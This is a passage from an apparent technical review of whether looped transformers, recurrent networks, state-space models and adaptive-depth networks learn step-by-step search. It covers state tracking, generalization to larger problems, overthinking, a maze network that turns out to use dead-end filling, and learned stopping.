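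Researchers could then record, layer by layer, when both networks converge, for several sequence lengths and depths. If weight sharing determines convergence time, the tied networks should take all their layers to converge, however many they have, while equally accurate untied networks should converge in a number of layers that grows with log n. If serial depth determines it, the curves for the tied and untied networks should coincide. If training is the main influence, changing the lengths or order of the training examples should shift both sets of curves together, and by more than untying the weights does. Testing networks with two, three or six distinct copies of the block would show whether the effect of untying is gradual. Running the same comparison on a branching graph, such as the eight-hop puzzle, would test whether any difference extends to search.

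## Does recurrence over tokens help? Recurrent networks and state-space models

Like a looped transformer, a recurrent network reuses its weights. It applies them once per token, so it also performs more serial steps on longer inputs. Both features should make step-by-step algorithms easier to learn. The experiments largely support this when the steps follow the order of the input, but the steps of a search often don't.

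### Tracking a state and searching

State tracking means working out the final state of something from a list of changes. Examples include the shuffles of Zhang and colleagues and the shell game, in which a performer swaps cups and the audience follows the one with the ball. The input lists every change, so a network only has to remember the current state. The graph walks of Wu and colleagues are also closer to tracking than to search, because every node in their graphs has exactly one successor.

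Search also requires remembering alternatives. In the eight-hop puzzle, a depth-first search that visits 0, 1, 2, x and y reaches a dead end at y. To continue, it needs the path back to node 2, a record of the nodes it has visited, and the other edge out of node 2. A network that only tracked a position would need to remember just y. Most experiments on recurrent networks test tracking, so they provide only indirect evidence about search.

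### How much data each architecture needs

In the largest comparison, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to measure how many examples different architectures need to learn state tracking. The main task was addition modulo m, which keeps only the remainder after division by m. For m = 5, the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 has the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. The number of possible states, m, ranged from 2 to 100, and the maximum sequence length ranged from 5 to 30 numbers.

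The study compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks. One was an LSTM, a classical design with a nonlinear update. The other was a dense state-space model, whose update is linear but uses a full matrix that depends on the current token. For each setting, it looked for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The test sequences were new, but no longer than those in training.

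When the networks had to give the running total at every token, the transformer needed about two million examples to learn sums of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, while the LSTM needed at most 253 and the dense state-space model at most 25. The transformer needed only about 1,700 examples when it wrote out the running totals after reading the whole input. When training scored only the final answer, transformers learned only the smallest problems, but the dense state-space model learned sums of up to 30 numbers modulo 5 from about 1,100 examples. This setting is the most relevant to internal search, because the network has to discover the intermediate steps itself.

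All the networks needed more data as the number of states grew. With totals at every token and sequences of up to 20 numbers, the dense model needed 10 examples for m = 5 and about 6,700 for m = 100. It needed fewer examples when the sequences were longer, because a long sequence trains the same update more times. For m = 20, it needed 633 examples of up to five numbers but only 116 of up to 30. The transformer needed more examples for longer sequences, and the number it needed grew much faster with the number of states.

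To measure how far practice at one length helps with others, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

κ = (total examples needed by separate networks, one for each length) / (examples needed by one network for all lengths).

If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help with the other lengths. The table gives κ for adding two to ten numbers modulo 5.

| What the network has to output | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
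|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.82 | 21.09 | 35.13 |
| Running totals after the whole input | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Running total at every token | 1.12 | 4.10 | 9.83 |

The 0.28 means that one transformer for all nine lengths needed over three times as many examples as nine separate transformers combined. Results were similar for shuffles of five objects, where Mamba shared somewhat more than the transformer but still little. High factors were also associated with generalization to longer sequences. On sequences twice the training length, the transformers performed at chance in almost every setting, while the recurrent networks that output a total at every token were usually perfect.

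Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each architecture can postpone. A transformer can return to any earlier token, so it can leave the work until the end and learn a separate method for each length. A recurrent network loses whatever it doesn't store in memory, which pushes it to update its state immediately, by a rule that works at every step. The difference must lie largely in learning, because addition modulo m is in TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. But Ebrahimi and colleagues infer shared mechanisms from counts of examples, without examining the networks' internal computation. They also didn't test a looped transformer, so they can't separate the effect of reusing weights from that of being unable to look back.

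Recurrence alone does not guarantee the advantage. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* compares several architectures on counting beyond the range seen in training. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, it finds that classical recurrent networks generalize naturally, while transformers and state-space models struggle.

### Why a linear update loses serial power

A classical recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, so hardware has to finish one step before it starts the next. State-space models avoid this delay with a linear update, sᵢ = Aᵢsᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ. Starting from an empty memory, three updates give

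s₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃.

Hardware can compute the three terms separately and then add them. That makes training fast, but it also means the chain of dependent steps may be much shorter than the text.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the chain has constant length in two common designs. In S4, an early state-space model, A is the same for every token, so a product such as A₃A₂ is a power of A. In Mamba, A varies with the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the memory by its own factor. Multiplying diagonal matrices only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. Threshold circuits of constant depth can compute both kinds of product, so a fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers can only solve problems in TC⁰, like a fixed-depth transformer. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, neither model can combine sequences of shuffles of five objects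 at every length, although a classical recurrent network can with a single layer.

Diagonal matrices also give the same product in either order, so diagonal updates cannot directly represent changes whose order matters, such as shuffles.

Merrill and colleagues tested the theory on three groups with 60 elements each, so that the composition tables were equally large. The first was A₅, the even shuffles of five objects. The second was addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. In the third, order matters but the problem lies in TC⁰. One layer of a classical recurrent network was enough for all three groups at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences in both groups where order matters. The theory predicts this for A₅ but not for the group in TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures may be unable to express the solution, or that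 training may fail to find it.

State-space models still did at least as well as transformers with the same number of layers in the groups where order matters. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) likewise finds that the two architectures have overlapping but distinct strengths. State-space models can exactly solve some simple tracking tasks that transformers struggle with, namely those that don't require counting in cycles, such as remembering whether someone last pressed "on" or "off". Tracking a light toggled by a single button does require counting in cycles, because the light's state depends on whether the number of presses is odd.

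### Repairing the update

One repair is to put the nonlinearity back, which makes the model a classical recurrent network and slows down training. The other is to keep the update linear but let a full matrix vary with the token. Such a model can still run in parallel by combining neighbouring matrices in pairs, although the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Merrill and colleagues built a model of this kind that learned A₅ with one layer.

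Full matrices are expensive, so later designs use simpler ones. The DeltaNet family multiplies the memory by

I − βkkᵀ,

where the token determines the number β and the vector k, which has length 1. This is a generalized Householder matrix. It multiplies the part of the memory that points along k by 1 − β and leaves everything perpendicular to k alone. In the original design β lies between 0 and 1, so the factor 1 − β (an eigenvalue of the matrix) is never negative. An extension lets β rise to 2, which allows factors down to −1.

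For example, if a memory holds two numbers, (a, b), and k = (1, −1)/√2, an update with β = 1 replaces both numbers with their average, so the network loses their order. An update with β = 2 swaps them, giving (b, a). *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) shows that without negative factors such a network cannot even learn parity, which requires flipping between two states.

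A single matrix of this kind can make one swap per token, but a token may require a more complicated shuffle. Moving the first of three objects to the end, for example, takes two swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) therefore multiplies several Householder matrices at each token. With n of them, one layer can track any shuffles of up to n + 1 objects, so four matrices are enough for five objects. Each update takes more computation as n rises. The network can learn to set β to zero for some matrices at tokens that need fewer changes, which is a limited form of adaptive computation.

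The repair that allows negative factors is not yet standard in large models. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a seven-billion-parameter language model that alternates three layers of a DeltaNet variant with one layer of attention. The paper notes that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use a similar recurrent layer without the repair. In its small-scale tests, a linear network with the repair tracked swaps almost perfectly even as their number grew, while a transformer's accuracy fell quickly.

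Nonlinear designs have also improved. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *M²RNN* that classical recurrent networks fell behind in language modelling mainly because their memories were too small. A memory of d numbers needs a d × d matrix of weights, so enlarging it soon becomes impractical. Their network stores a matrix instead of a vector, which gives it a much larger memory for the same number of weights. It tracked shuffles of three objects perfectly on sequences longer than those in training, though tracking three objects is easier than tracking five. A seven-billion-parameter model that combined it with attention had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 lower than a comparable DeltaNet hybrid, with recurrent memories a third of the size. The update still has to run one token at a time, but replacing just one recurrent layer in an existing hybrid brought similar gains in accuracy and slowed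 training only slightly.

### Fitting a graph into a fixed-size memory

These repairs help a network follow a sequence of changes that arrives in the right order. Suppose the input gives node 0 as the start, then lists the edges of the eight-hop puzzle in order of their distance from node 0. The network could keep one bit for each of the 14 nodes, starting with 1 for node 0 and 0 for the others. When it reads an edge u → v, it sets v's bit to 1 if u's bit is 1. After one reading, the bit for node 8 is 1 and the bit for w is 0. This is an outward search done by state tracking, with the set of reachable nodes as the state.

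The same method fails if the edges arrive in reverse order. When the network reads 7 → 8, node 7's bit is still 0, so nothing changes. By the end it has found only node 1. Reading the list eight times would solve the puzzle for any edge order, because each reading extends the search by at least one hop. If the network reads the list only once, it has to store the edges, and after the last edge it has few serial steps left to join them.

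A transformer doesn't have to compress the graph, since attention can look back at 7 → 8 when the search reaches node 7. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that this difference matters for deciding whether an undirected graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects each pair of nodes.

The proof uses graphs with two hubs, P and Q, and a row of numbered nodes. An edge joins each numbered node to one of the hubs, for example 1–P, 2–Q, 3–P and 4–Q. The final edge joins two neighbours in the row, such as 2–3. If the neighbours belong to different hubs, this edge connects the two halves of the graph and makes it a tree. If they belong to the same hub, the edge closes a cycle and the halves remain separate. Because the final edge could join any two neighbours, the network's memory must contain one bit for each neighbouring pair before it reads that edge,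 so the memory has to grow in proportion to the number of nodes. A chain of thought produced afterwards cannot recover information that the memory has lost.

By contrast, a transformer of fixed size can solve the problem by writing out a depth-first search and looking up each edge when needed. Wen and colleagues also compared small Mamba models and transformers on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Mamba's accuracy with a written search fell quickly as the graphs grew, but was almost perfect when it could retrieve parts of its input with search queries. Neither architecture solved the problem without writing anything, so the experiment shows that attention helps with written search, but not that it makes internal search easier to learn.

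The memory limit is also a poor explanation for failures on small puzzles. A graph with 14 nodes has 182 possible directed edges, so about 60 bits are enough to record which twelve are present, and each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers. The limit matters more for long inputs. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer would store 268 million numbers. A recurrent memory may also hold less than its size suggests, because new associations can overwrite old ones when there are too many. A fixed memory matters less when the input repeatedly shows the whole problem, as it does for a recurrent agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

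Hybrid models combine a recurrent update with attention. Wen and colleagues proved that adding a single attention layer to a linear recurrent network lets it solve every polynomial-time problem if it can also write out intermediate steps. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues studied a task that requires no written steps. Five variables hold positions in a long list of bits, a series of commands swaps their values, and the network must report the bit at the position the first variable ends up holding. Recurrent layers can track the swaps, and attention can then look up the bit. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, neither a fixed-depth transformer nor a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory can do the task at every length. In the experiments, only the hybrid remained accurate as the list and the number of swaps grew.

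That task is closer to search than tracking alone is, but it takes only one switch between tracking and looking up. A hop-by-hop search of the eight-hop puzzle has to look up the edges from the current candidates and then update the candidates, eight times. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether a hybrid that switches repeatedly between the two kinds of layer can express more than one that switches once.

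Another approach is to make the recurrence follow the graph. State-space models pass information along a line, from each token to the next. *Chimera* (Lahoti, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) replaces the line with an arbitrary graph and adds up the influence along paths of every length. If A is the matrix of edges, the sum is I + A + A² + …, and in the eight-hop puzzle the term A⁸ would connect node 0 to node 8. But Chimera receives the graph as part of its structure and follows the edges by design, so solving such a puzzle would be little evidence about whether training favours search.

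### The missing comparison

No study appears to have trained transformers, looped transformers, classical recurrent networks and state-space models on the same search task, although partial comparisons may exist. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* covers only transformers. The comparison by Ebrahimi and colleagues includes several recurrent designs, but not looped transformers or a search task.

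An experiment could use the balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues, which remove the known shortcuts. The start and goal would come before the edges, so that a recurrent network could begin searching as it read. The edges would come in order of distance from the start, in random order, or in random order several times over. Training would score only the first move, and the networks would have to answer without writing anything first. As in the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the main measure would be the smallest training set from which each architecture learns the task.

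If memory is the obstacle, adding irrelevant edges should hurt the recurrent networks even when the required lookahead stays the same, and repeating the list should help them. If the obstacle is too few serial steps after the last edge, adding blank tokens at the end should help a classical recurrent network, because it performs an update at each one. If reusing an update itself favours search, both looped and recurrent networks should need fewer examples than an untied transformer on graphs small enough for every network to store and search. Probes could then test whether the networks represent the distractor branches before rejecting them, which would distinguish search from only following the correct path.

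## Do looped networks solve larger problems when run for longer?

A looped network can run for more passes after training than it did during training. An untied network can't, because each of its layers runs only once. Researchers can therefore train a looped network on small problems, then give it larger ones and let it run for longer. Extra passes should not help if the network has only fitted patterns peculiar to small problems, so if they turn wrong answers into right ones, it has probably learned a procedure it can keep repeating.

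A looped network that solves larger problems when run for longer is not necessarily searching. A common task in these tests is prefix sums, in which the network outputs, for each bit in a string, 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answer is 1, 1, 0, 1. Each output depends only on the previous output and the current bit, so a network can handle strings of any length without considering alternatives.

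### Small problems in training, larger ones in testing

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, ran the test on prefix sums, mazes and chess puzzles. Their looped networks repeated a block of four convolutional layers, which combine each position with its neighbours. They compared these with untied networks, which were identical except that every block had its own weights. For prefix sums, the networks trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits. For mazes, they trained on 9 × 9 grids and were tested on 13 × 13 grids. For chess, they trained on 600,000 easier puzzles and were tested on 100,000 harder ones.

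At equal depth, the looped networks did somewhat better than the untied ones. With 48 layers, they got 35% of the 40-bit strings entirely right, compared with 23% for the untied networks. With 44 layers, they solved 30% of the larger mazes, compared with 23%. Extra passes made a bigger difference, raising accuracy on the longer strings above 90%. On the larger mazes, networks trained with 20 passes went from solving about half to more than 70% when run for 25. The gains were small in chess, where the board stays the same size. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that a puzzle's difficulty for people may be a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

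Untied networks with 132 to 528 layers fitted the 32-bit training strings well, but the best of them solved only 27% of the 44-bit strings, so a lack of layers does not explain their failure. Both kinds of network could learn the larger problems, and solved nearly all of them when trained on problems of that size. When trained on the same small problems, the two architectures learned solutions that differed on larger ones, which is what an inductive bias means. This is good evidence for the weight-sharing view, but only as it applies to iteration.

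### Overthinking

Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the pass at which the network was most confident. This partly hid the fact that many looped networks reach the right answer and then lose it if they keep running. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) called this overthinking and introduced two remedies.

The first remedy is to give the block the original problem again at every pass, alongside the current hidden state. Otherwise the hidden state is the network's only record of the problem, and small errors can build up in it over hundreds of passes. The second, progressive loss, is a training method that runs the network for a random number of passes, n, and then for another k. Training adjusts the weights as if the run had begun after the first n passes, so the block has to improve whatever partial solution it receives.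 Because n varies, the network can't rely on behaviour specific to a particular pass, such as the fifth.

Bansal and colleagues tested networks with both remedies on far larger problems than before. The networks never ran for more than 30 passes during training.

| Network | 512-bit strings, after training on 32 bits | 59 × 59 mazes, after training on 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Input repeated, progressive loss | 97% | 97% |
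| Input repeated only | about the same, but with twice as many passes | 83% |
| Progressive loss only | almost none | none |
| Neither | none | none |

The best networks also solved 74% of 201 × 201 mazes, and most of their wrong answers were off by a single pixel. Solving one 801 × 801 maze took 20,000 passes, or about 100,000 layers. In chess, the remedies raised accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy stayed level with more passes, whereas that of the other looped networks declined after about 70.

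Bansal and colleagues also interfered with networks that had already solved a problem. When they set the whole hidden state to zero after 50 passes, the network solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network again reached the solution to the maze in its input. When they flipped one bit of a string, recovery took longer the earlier the bit was, because an earlier bit affects more of the later totals. These tests show that the networks continue to compute from the input rather than just keeping an earlier result.

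The remedies do not always work. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) notes that overthinking can persist in networks with small hidden states even when they are trained with progressive loss. The number of loops used in training also matters. Some looped transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained with few loops got 75% of the positions right on addition modulo 60 after eight loops, but 5% after 48. Networks trained on shuffles of five objects with one loop per position kept improving until they had solved nearly the whole sequence.

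### What convolution contributes

Convolution makes the small-to-large test easier on prefix sums and mazes. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so a rule learned on a 9 × 9 maze applies unchanged to every square of a larger one. Both tasks also suit a local rule. In prefix sums, a running total moves from each bit to the next, and in a maze, a square's neighbours determine whether it is a dead end. Convolution has no such advantage on the eight-hop puzzle, because edges that share a node may be far apart in the shuffled list.

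Convolution also limits how far information can travel. With the usual three-position filters, information moves one position per layer. The last output for a 512-bit string depends on the first bit, 511 positions away, but the untied networks of Bansal and colleagues had about 124 layers. The first bit could not affect that output, whatever the networks had learned, so their failure on these strings is no evidence about which algorithm they learned. The 44-bit test with 528 layers is much fairer, because those networks could take in the whole string.

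A related experiment used dilated filters, which skip positions to reach further without extra layers. With these filters and 36 layers, looped networks solved about 50% of 13 × 13 mazes and untied networks solved 27%. The looped results varied a lot between runs, but the reach of the filters does not easily explain a gap this large at equal depth.

### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) proposes path independence as an explanation for why some networks benefit from extra passes. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same state or cycle of states wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly replacing z with (z + 1)/2 is path independent because z approaches 1 from any starting value. If z is instead replaced with z + 1 each time, the result depends on the starting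 value and the number of steps, so the process is not path independent.

Anil and colleagues measured the property by running a network on two inputs, running it again with each input starting from the other's final hidden state, and comparing the new final states with the old ones. A score of 1 means that the network returned to the same states. A network that scored 0.32 solved 87% of 13 × 13 mazes, and one that scored 1.00 solved all of them. When the researchers deliberately chose bad starting states, the first network's accuracy fell to zero and the second's did not change.

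They also changed how the networks were trained. Using random starting states for half the examples, or a random number of passes, made networks both more path independent and more accurate on longer strings. Penalising networks for reaching the same state from different starts made them less path independent and less accurate. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that path independence improves accuracy, although random starts might also help in other ways, such as by making the network more tolerant of errors.

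A path-independent network reaches the same answer from every starting point, but that answer may be wrong. In three comparisons of 16 training runs each, Zhang and colleagues found that path independence did not predict which looped transformers would generalize to longer sequences.

### A maze solver that fills in dead ends

In one of the maze pictures that Schwarzschild and colleagues published, the network's output contains two routes after four passes and only the correct one by the seventh. Like the other maze results, this looks like search, but a simpler method called dead-end filling could produce the same picture. It blocks every square that has only one open neighbour, unless that square is the start or the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, only the solution remains.

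*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues uses dead-end filling. On about 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the mistakes. Dead-end filling fails on mazes with loops, because squares on a loop always have two open neighbours. The network also left the loops in its answers, and running it for more than 30 passes made no difference.

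The network doesn't match dead-end filling perfectly. Every training maze started at a dead end. When the start had several open neighbours instead, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them. With dead-end starts, the same network solved every test maze up to 99 × 99. A network can therefore scale to problems more than a hundred times larger in area and still fail on small ones that differ in a seemingly minor way.

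Dead-end filling is iterative, but it is not search in the sense of generating and evaluating candidate routes. In the eight-hop puzzle, it would remove the distractor branch by deleting y and then x, without following any path from node 0. Larger mazes have longer dead ends, so the method needs more passes on them, as a search would. A network that solves larger mazes when run for more passes could therefore be using either method.

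Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes, some of which had loops. Adding even a few loops to the training mazes raised overall accuracy sharply, but the networks became worse at scaling to larger mazes, and no clear algorithm matched their answers. Two looped network designs with different training methods generalized about equally well, which suggests that the variety of the training mazes mattered more than the choice between those designs.

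### Looped transformers and longer inputs

Transformers are a harder test because they lack the built-in local rule of a convolution. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that an ordinary transformer will probably generalize to inputs longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task. RASP-L is a small programming language that has no loops and whose operations a transformer can learn easily. Sorting and counting have short RASP-L programs, but no such program is known for addition or parity in their usual form.

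Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, extended the idea to tasks that repeat one RASP-L program, P, a number of times that depends on the input's length n:

answer = finish(Pᵀ⁽ⁿ⁾(prepare(input))).

Parity and copying take n repetitions, and binary addition takes n + 1. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1 in binary), the first repetition adds the digits without carrying, which gives 10, and moves the carry one place left, which also gives 10. The second repetition adds these two numbers the same way and gives 00 with a carry of 100. The third adds these and gives 100, which is 4.

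Fan and colleagues trained looped transformers that received the original input at every pass. Training scored only the final answer, but it used the correct number of passes for each input. This favours handling one bit per pass, because the block has to finish a ten-bit string after ten passes and an eleven-bit string after eleven. The resulting networks generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives tested. In testing, the network ran either for the known number of passes or for the number that gave the most confident output.

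Knowing the number of steps is a large advantage. It gives away how the work divides into equal parts, and the speed law of Zhang and colleagues suggests that this strongly influences what each pass does. It is also information that a search problem usually withholds. A graph with twelve edges may have a path of eight hops to the goal or one of two, and the length of the list doesn't reveal which. (Designs that learn when to stop try to remove this need.)

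Kohli and colleagues avoided the assumption in their work on questions that require chaining several stored facts. They first trained the network on two-hop questions, then added a hop each time it reached 95% accuracy. They compared using a fixed number of passes with drawing a number between two and eight at random for each batch, regardless of chain length.

With more passes in testing, the networks could follow longer chains than any in training, and those trained with a random number of passes did best. Overthinking still prevented them from following very long chains. Receiving the input again at every pass was the remedy that had mattered most in the maze experiments. These networks lacked it, which may partly explain the failure, although nobody has tested this on this task. Like the other chain-following tasks, this one requires no choice between candidates.

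### When stable loops still fail

In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) explains mathematically why repeating the input matters. To run for any number of passes without losing its answer, a network needs a fixed point, which is a hidden state that another pass leaves unchanged. This fixed point must encode the answer and attract nearby states.

For example, if a loop's hidden state is a single number h and each pass replaces h with h/2, then h approaches 0 for every input, so the network loses the information about the problem. If each pass instead replaces h with h/2 + x, where x is the input, then h approaches 2x, which still depends on the problem. Labovich proved a general version of this result. Without repeated input, almost every setting of the weights gives a loop whose fixed points are isolated from one another, so the input can determine only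 which one the network reaches. With repeated input, the fixed point can shift smoothly as the input changes.

Stability also requires small errors to shrink from pass to pass. Near a fixed point, each pass multiplies a small error by roughly the same matrix, and the error shrinks toward zero if all the matrix's eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1. Rescaling the hidden state after every pass makes this easier. In the experiments, the best networks with rescaling beat the best ones without it by 13 percentage points on harder sudoku puzzles and 4.5 on harder chess puzzles.

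Labovich trained one-layer looped transformers with up to 30 passes and tested them with 500. A sudoku puzzle's difficulty was the number of times a conventional solver had to backtrack, so harder puzzles need more search. The table gives each kind of network's best average accuracy, in per cent, over all the settings tried.

| Network | Easier sudoku | Harder sudoku | Easier chess | Harder chess |
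|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, input repeated | 57.8 | 34.7 | 78.3 | 41.3 |
| Looped, input not repeated | 37.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 | 17.2 |
| 15 untied layers | 3.9 | 0.2 | 78.0 | 40.5 |

On prefix sums, the best looped networks with repeated input got 99.9% of 512-bit strings right after training on 32 bits, while looped networks without repeated input got none right. On chess, looping gave almost no advantage over the untied networks, which had about ten times as many parameters. On sudoku, the looped networks did far better, but the untied networks failed even on the easier puzzles, so their failure was not one of generalization. The untied networks also had only 15 layers, so greater depth might explain the looped networks' lead just as well as weight sharing does.

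The best looped networks failed on about two thirds of the harder sudoku puzzles, even with more than sixteen times as many passes as in training. A stable network can still settle on a wrong answer and stay there. The conditions also apply only near a fixed point, so they don't guarantee that the network gets near the right one. In a check on five puzzles per network, one kind of network reached a stable state on four puzzles but solved none of the harder set, while another reached one on only two but solved 37% of the harder set. Five puzzles is a small sample, but the mazes gave a similar result. The network that solved every maze up to 99 × 99 usually ended by alternating between two hidden states, both of which encoded the correct path.

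Tran and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to the training target. As a puzzle grows, wrong answers multiply much faster than right ones, yet training usually shows the network a single correct answer. They add noise to that answer and train a second network to distinguish the noisy versions from the first network's output. This improved accuracy and stability on larger mazes, harder chess puzzles and sudoku grids with more blanks. They didn't change the looped architecture, so at least some of the failures came from training.

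### Networks that learn textbook algorithms

The tests so far allow any algorithm that solves the problem. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) instead measures how well a network can execute a given algorithm. It covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including binary search, insertion sort, and breadth-first and depth-first search. It represents each problem as a graph of objects and their relations. The standard network encodes the graph, applies the same processing block repeatedly and decodes the result.

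The benchmark also supplies hints, which record the algorithm's variables at every step. In the bubble sort example from *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023), each hint contains the current order of the list and the two elements just compared. Training requires the network to predict the next hint at each pass and penalises every error. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) describes the option of sometimes replacing the predicted hints with the correct ones during training, so that an early mistake doesn't spoil the later steps. A network that reaches the right answer by different steps is still penalised. *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (2024) accordingly describes the aim as matching the algorithm's trajectory as well as its output.

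In the original set-up, the number of hints also sets how many passes the network runs during testing, so the network again receives the correct number of steps. A network that learns depth-first search this way shows that its architecture can express the algorithm and that detailed supervision can teach it. This isn't evidence that the architecture favours search, because the hints specified which algorithm to learn.

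According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of earlier work, networks trained without hints tend to learn parallel strategies. In sorting, for example, bubble sort compares one pair at a time, but a network that can compare all pairs at once can place each element by counting how many others are smaller. Both methods give the same final answer, so training on that answer alone does not favour the slower one.

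The two classic graph searches differ in the same way. Breadth-first search expands all the nodes at the same distance from the start together, as the hop-by-hop solution of the eight-hop puzzle does, so it suits a network that updates every node on each pass. Depth-first search moves to one node at a time. Computing the exact order in which it visits the nodes is one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so there is probably no fast parallel substitute. If hint-free networks favour parallel methods, they should learn breadth-first search much more easily than depth-first search, even when the block and the number of passes are the same.

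## Do networks that choose their own depth search better?

Fan and colleagues ran their looped networks for the correct number of passes on each input, but in a search problem that number is usually unknown in advance. An adaptive-depth network doesn't need it, so in principle it could keep searching until it finds an answer. In practice, learned stopping mainly saves computation. Networks that choose their own depth are usually about as accurate as the same networks run for the maximum number of steps.

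### How a network learns when to stop

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the best-known method. After every step, an extra output unit produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the scores add up to at least 0.99. The final output is a weighted average of the outputs at all steps. Each step's weight is its halting score, except for the last step, whose weight brings the total to 1.

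Suppose a network solves the eight-hop puzzle by joining paths, which takes three steps. Until the third step it can't distinguish node 8 from w, so its confidence in node 8 is 0.5.

| Step | Halting score | Confidence in node 8 | Weight (Graves) | Stopping probability (PonderNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

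The scores add up to 0.5 after two steps and 1.1 after three, so the network stops at the third. Its final confidence is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.75 rather than 1.0, because the average includes the first two steps, before the network had computed the answer.

To discourage needless steps, training adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = τ × (number of steps + weight of the last step),

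which is 3.5τ here. The number of steps changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. It reduces the last weight instead, by raising the earlier scores. If the first two scores add up to 0.99, the third step disappears, and the network stops before it has joined the paths. The choice of τ is therefore delicate, and Graves found that the networks were quite sensitive to it. Graves also tried penalising the expected number of steps, but the networks found a way around this. They put most of the halting probability on the first step, kept running, and made the numbers in the last step's output so large that they dominated the average.

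Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treat each score as the probability of stopping at that step if the network hasn't stopped already. The probability of stopping at step 2 is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. With a limit of three steps, the third gets the remaining 0.56. The network returns the answer from the step at which it stops, so in this example it would stop too early 44% of the time. Training minimises

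Σ pₙ × lossₙ + β × (distance between p and a preset distribution),

where pₙ is the probability of stopping at step n. The second term pulls the average number of steps towards a value chosen by the experimenter. It also keeps some probability on every step, so that the network goes on trying different depths.

### Whether harder problems get more steps

Graves tested the method on parity, with up to 64 bits presented all at once. Without extra steps, a small recurrent network got almost 40% of the answers wrong. When extra steps were allowed and the penalty for them was low enough, the error fell below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits. On addition, the most efficient networks took about one step per digit. The number of steps matched difficulty less well on a task that chained logical operations, where some networks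 took more than ten steps to evaluate a single operation.

Banino and colleagues' network needed only about three steps for parity, so each step must have handled many bits at once. They trained another network on inputs of up to 48 bits and tested it on inputs of 49 to 96 bits. It increased its steps to about five and answered almost perfectly, while Graves's method did no better than chance.

*Universal Transformers* (2018) applied Graves's method separately at each token position. When one position stops, later passes copy its state unchanged while the others continue. For a single model trained on 20 simple question-answering tasks, the method lowered the average error from 0.47% to 0.29% with the larger training set and from 8.5% to 7.8% with the smaller one. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later versions of the architecture often left out learned stopping.

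One reason may be that it is hard to train a network to choose when to stop. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that looped transformers trained on binary addition with a PonderNet-style loss often stopped at almost the same step every time. This loss gives the most training to the steps where the network is most likely to stop, so an early tendency to stop at a particular step can reinforce itself.

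Parity and addition, like prefix sums, don't require considering alternatives, so evidence of search has to come from puzzles in which a plausible choice can turn out to be wrong.

### Small recursive puzzle solvers

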